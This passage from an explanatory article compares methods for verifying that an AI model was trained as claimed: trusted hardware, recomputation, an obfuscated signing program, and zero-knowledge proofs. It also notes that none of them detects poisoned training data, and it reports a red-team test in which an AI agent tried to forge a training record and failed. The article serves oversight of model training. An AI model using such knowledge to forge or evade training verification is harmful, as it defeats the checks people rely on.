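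Like the other systems, the method does not detect poison in the declared data. For fine-tuning, Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer cannot hide much in the base weights without the verifier noticing, which is optimistic for a model downloaded from a hub.

#### Overhead, and the program that holds the keys

With 1% of updates checked, the system had an overhead of up to 19% and increased GPU memory use by up to 11% when training a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two H100 GPUs. This setup suits the method because the prover can copy data while the GPUs wait for each other.

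The prover's signing component is the weak point because it runs on the suspect's machine. In the practical version, Liu and Sharma protect its keys by obfuscation, which makes a program hard to read or alter. They asked an AI agent based on Kimi K3 to forge a tape, and it tried for eight hours without success. They did not commission a professional security audit and do not claim that the protection is complete. Researchers have extracted keys even from processors designed to protect them, so this test is weak evidence that software alone can protect a key.

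An auditor could avoid trusting this program by choosing which updates to check and repeating them on its own GPUs of the same type. The company would have to save its weights and optimizer state before each chosen update. For full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model with Adam, a common optimizer, saving these as 32-bit numbers would take about 96 GB per update, or 4.5 TB for 47 updates. The auditor would also need access to the data, which the tape keeps private.

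Liu and Sharma's formal security argument assumes a different replacement, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly. Their overhead figures, however, are for the obfuscated version.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could show that every training update was computed correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The trainer commits to both, expresses the training calculation as equations, and computes a proof that they all hold. The verifier needs to trust only the cryptography and the software that implements it.

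Checking can be much cheaper than calculating. Suppose a trainer claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C. Instead of multiplying them again, the verifier picks a random vector r and checks whether

C × r = A × (B × r).

For A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [2 0; 1 3] and r = (1, 2), the right-hand side is (16, 34). The correct product, [4 6; 10 12], gives the same value on the left-hand side. If the trainer changes the 12 to 13, the left-hand side becomes (16, 36), and the check fails. Proof systems use related shortcuts, but constructing the proof still takes the trainer a lot of extra work.

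Abbaszadeh and three co-authors presented zero-knowledge proofs of training for deep neural networks in 2024. Liu and Sharma report that zkDL, a system published in 2025, needs less than a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to parameter count, one second per update would become 800 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 4,700 updates would take about six weeks. PAL\*M fine-tuned and attested a model of that size in under five hours.

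Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue in the title of a 2026 paper that zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training "is possible". Liu and Sharma describe the paper as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware, so it is not yet evidence of a working system at that scale. Chantasantitam and colleagues chose TEEs because they judge that existing zero-knowledge approaches do not combine efficiency, scalability, versatility and security.

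| Method | What the verifier must trust | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | The processor and GPU makers, and the physical security of the machine | 11–13% for training on eight B200s; in a separate test, 1.4% for attesting fine-tuning | 43 billion parameters trained; 8 billion fine-tuned with an attested dataset |
| Full recomputation | Its own machines, and a training run that repeats exactly | A second training run | Depends on the verifier's budget |
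| Training Witnesses | An obfuscated program on the trainer's machine | Up to 19% more time and 11% more GPU memory | 2.02 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and its implementation | Under a second per update for 10 million parameters | 10 million parameters in zkDL |

Full recomputation also requires the verifier to repeat the training run, whereas the other methods put most of the work on the trainer. The other methods are therefore more practical for a customer of the invoice company, who has no GPUs to spare for checking a supplier's model.
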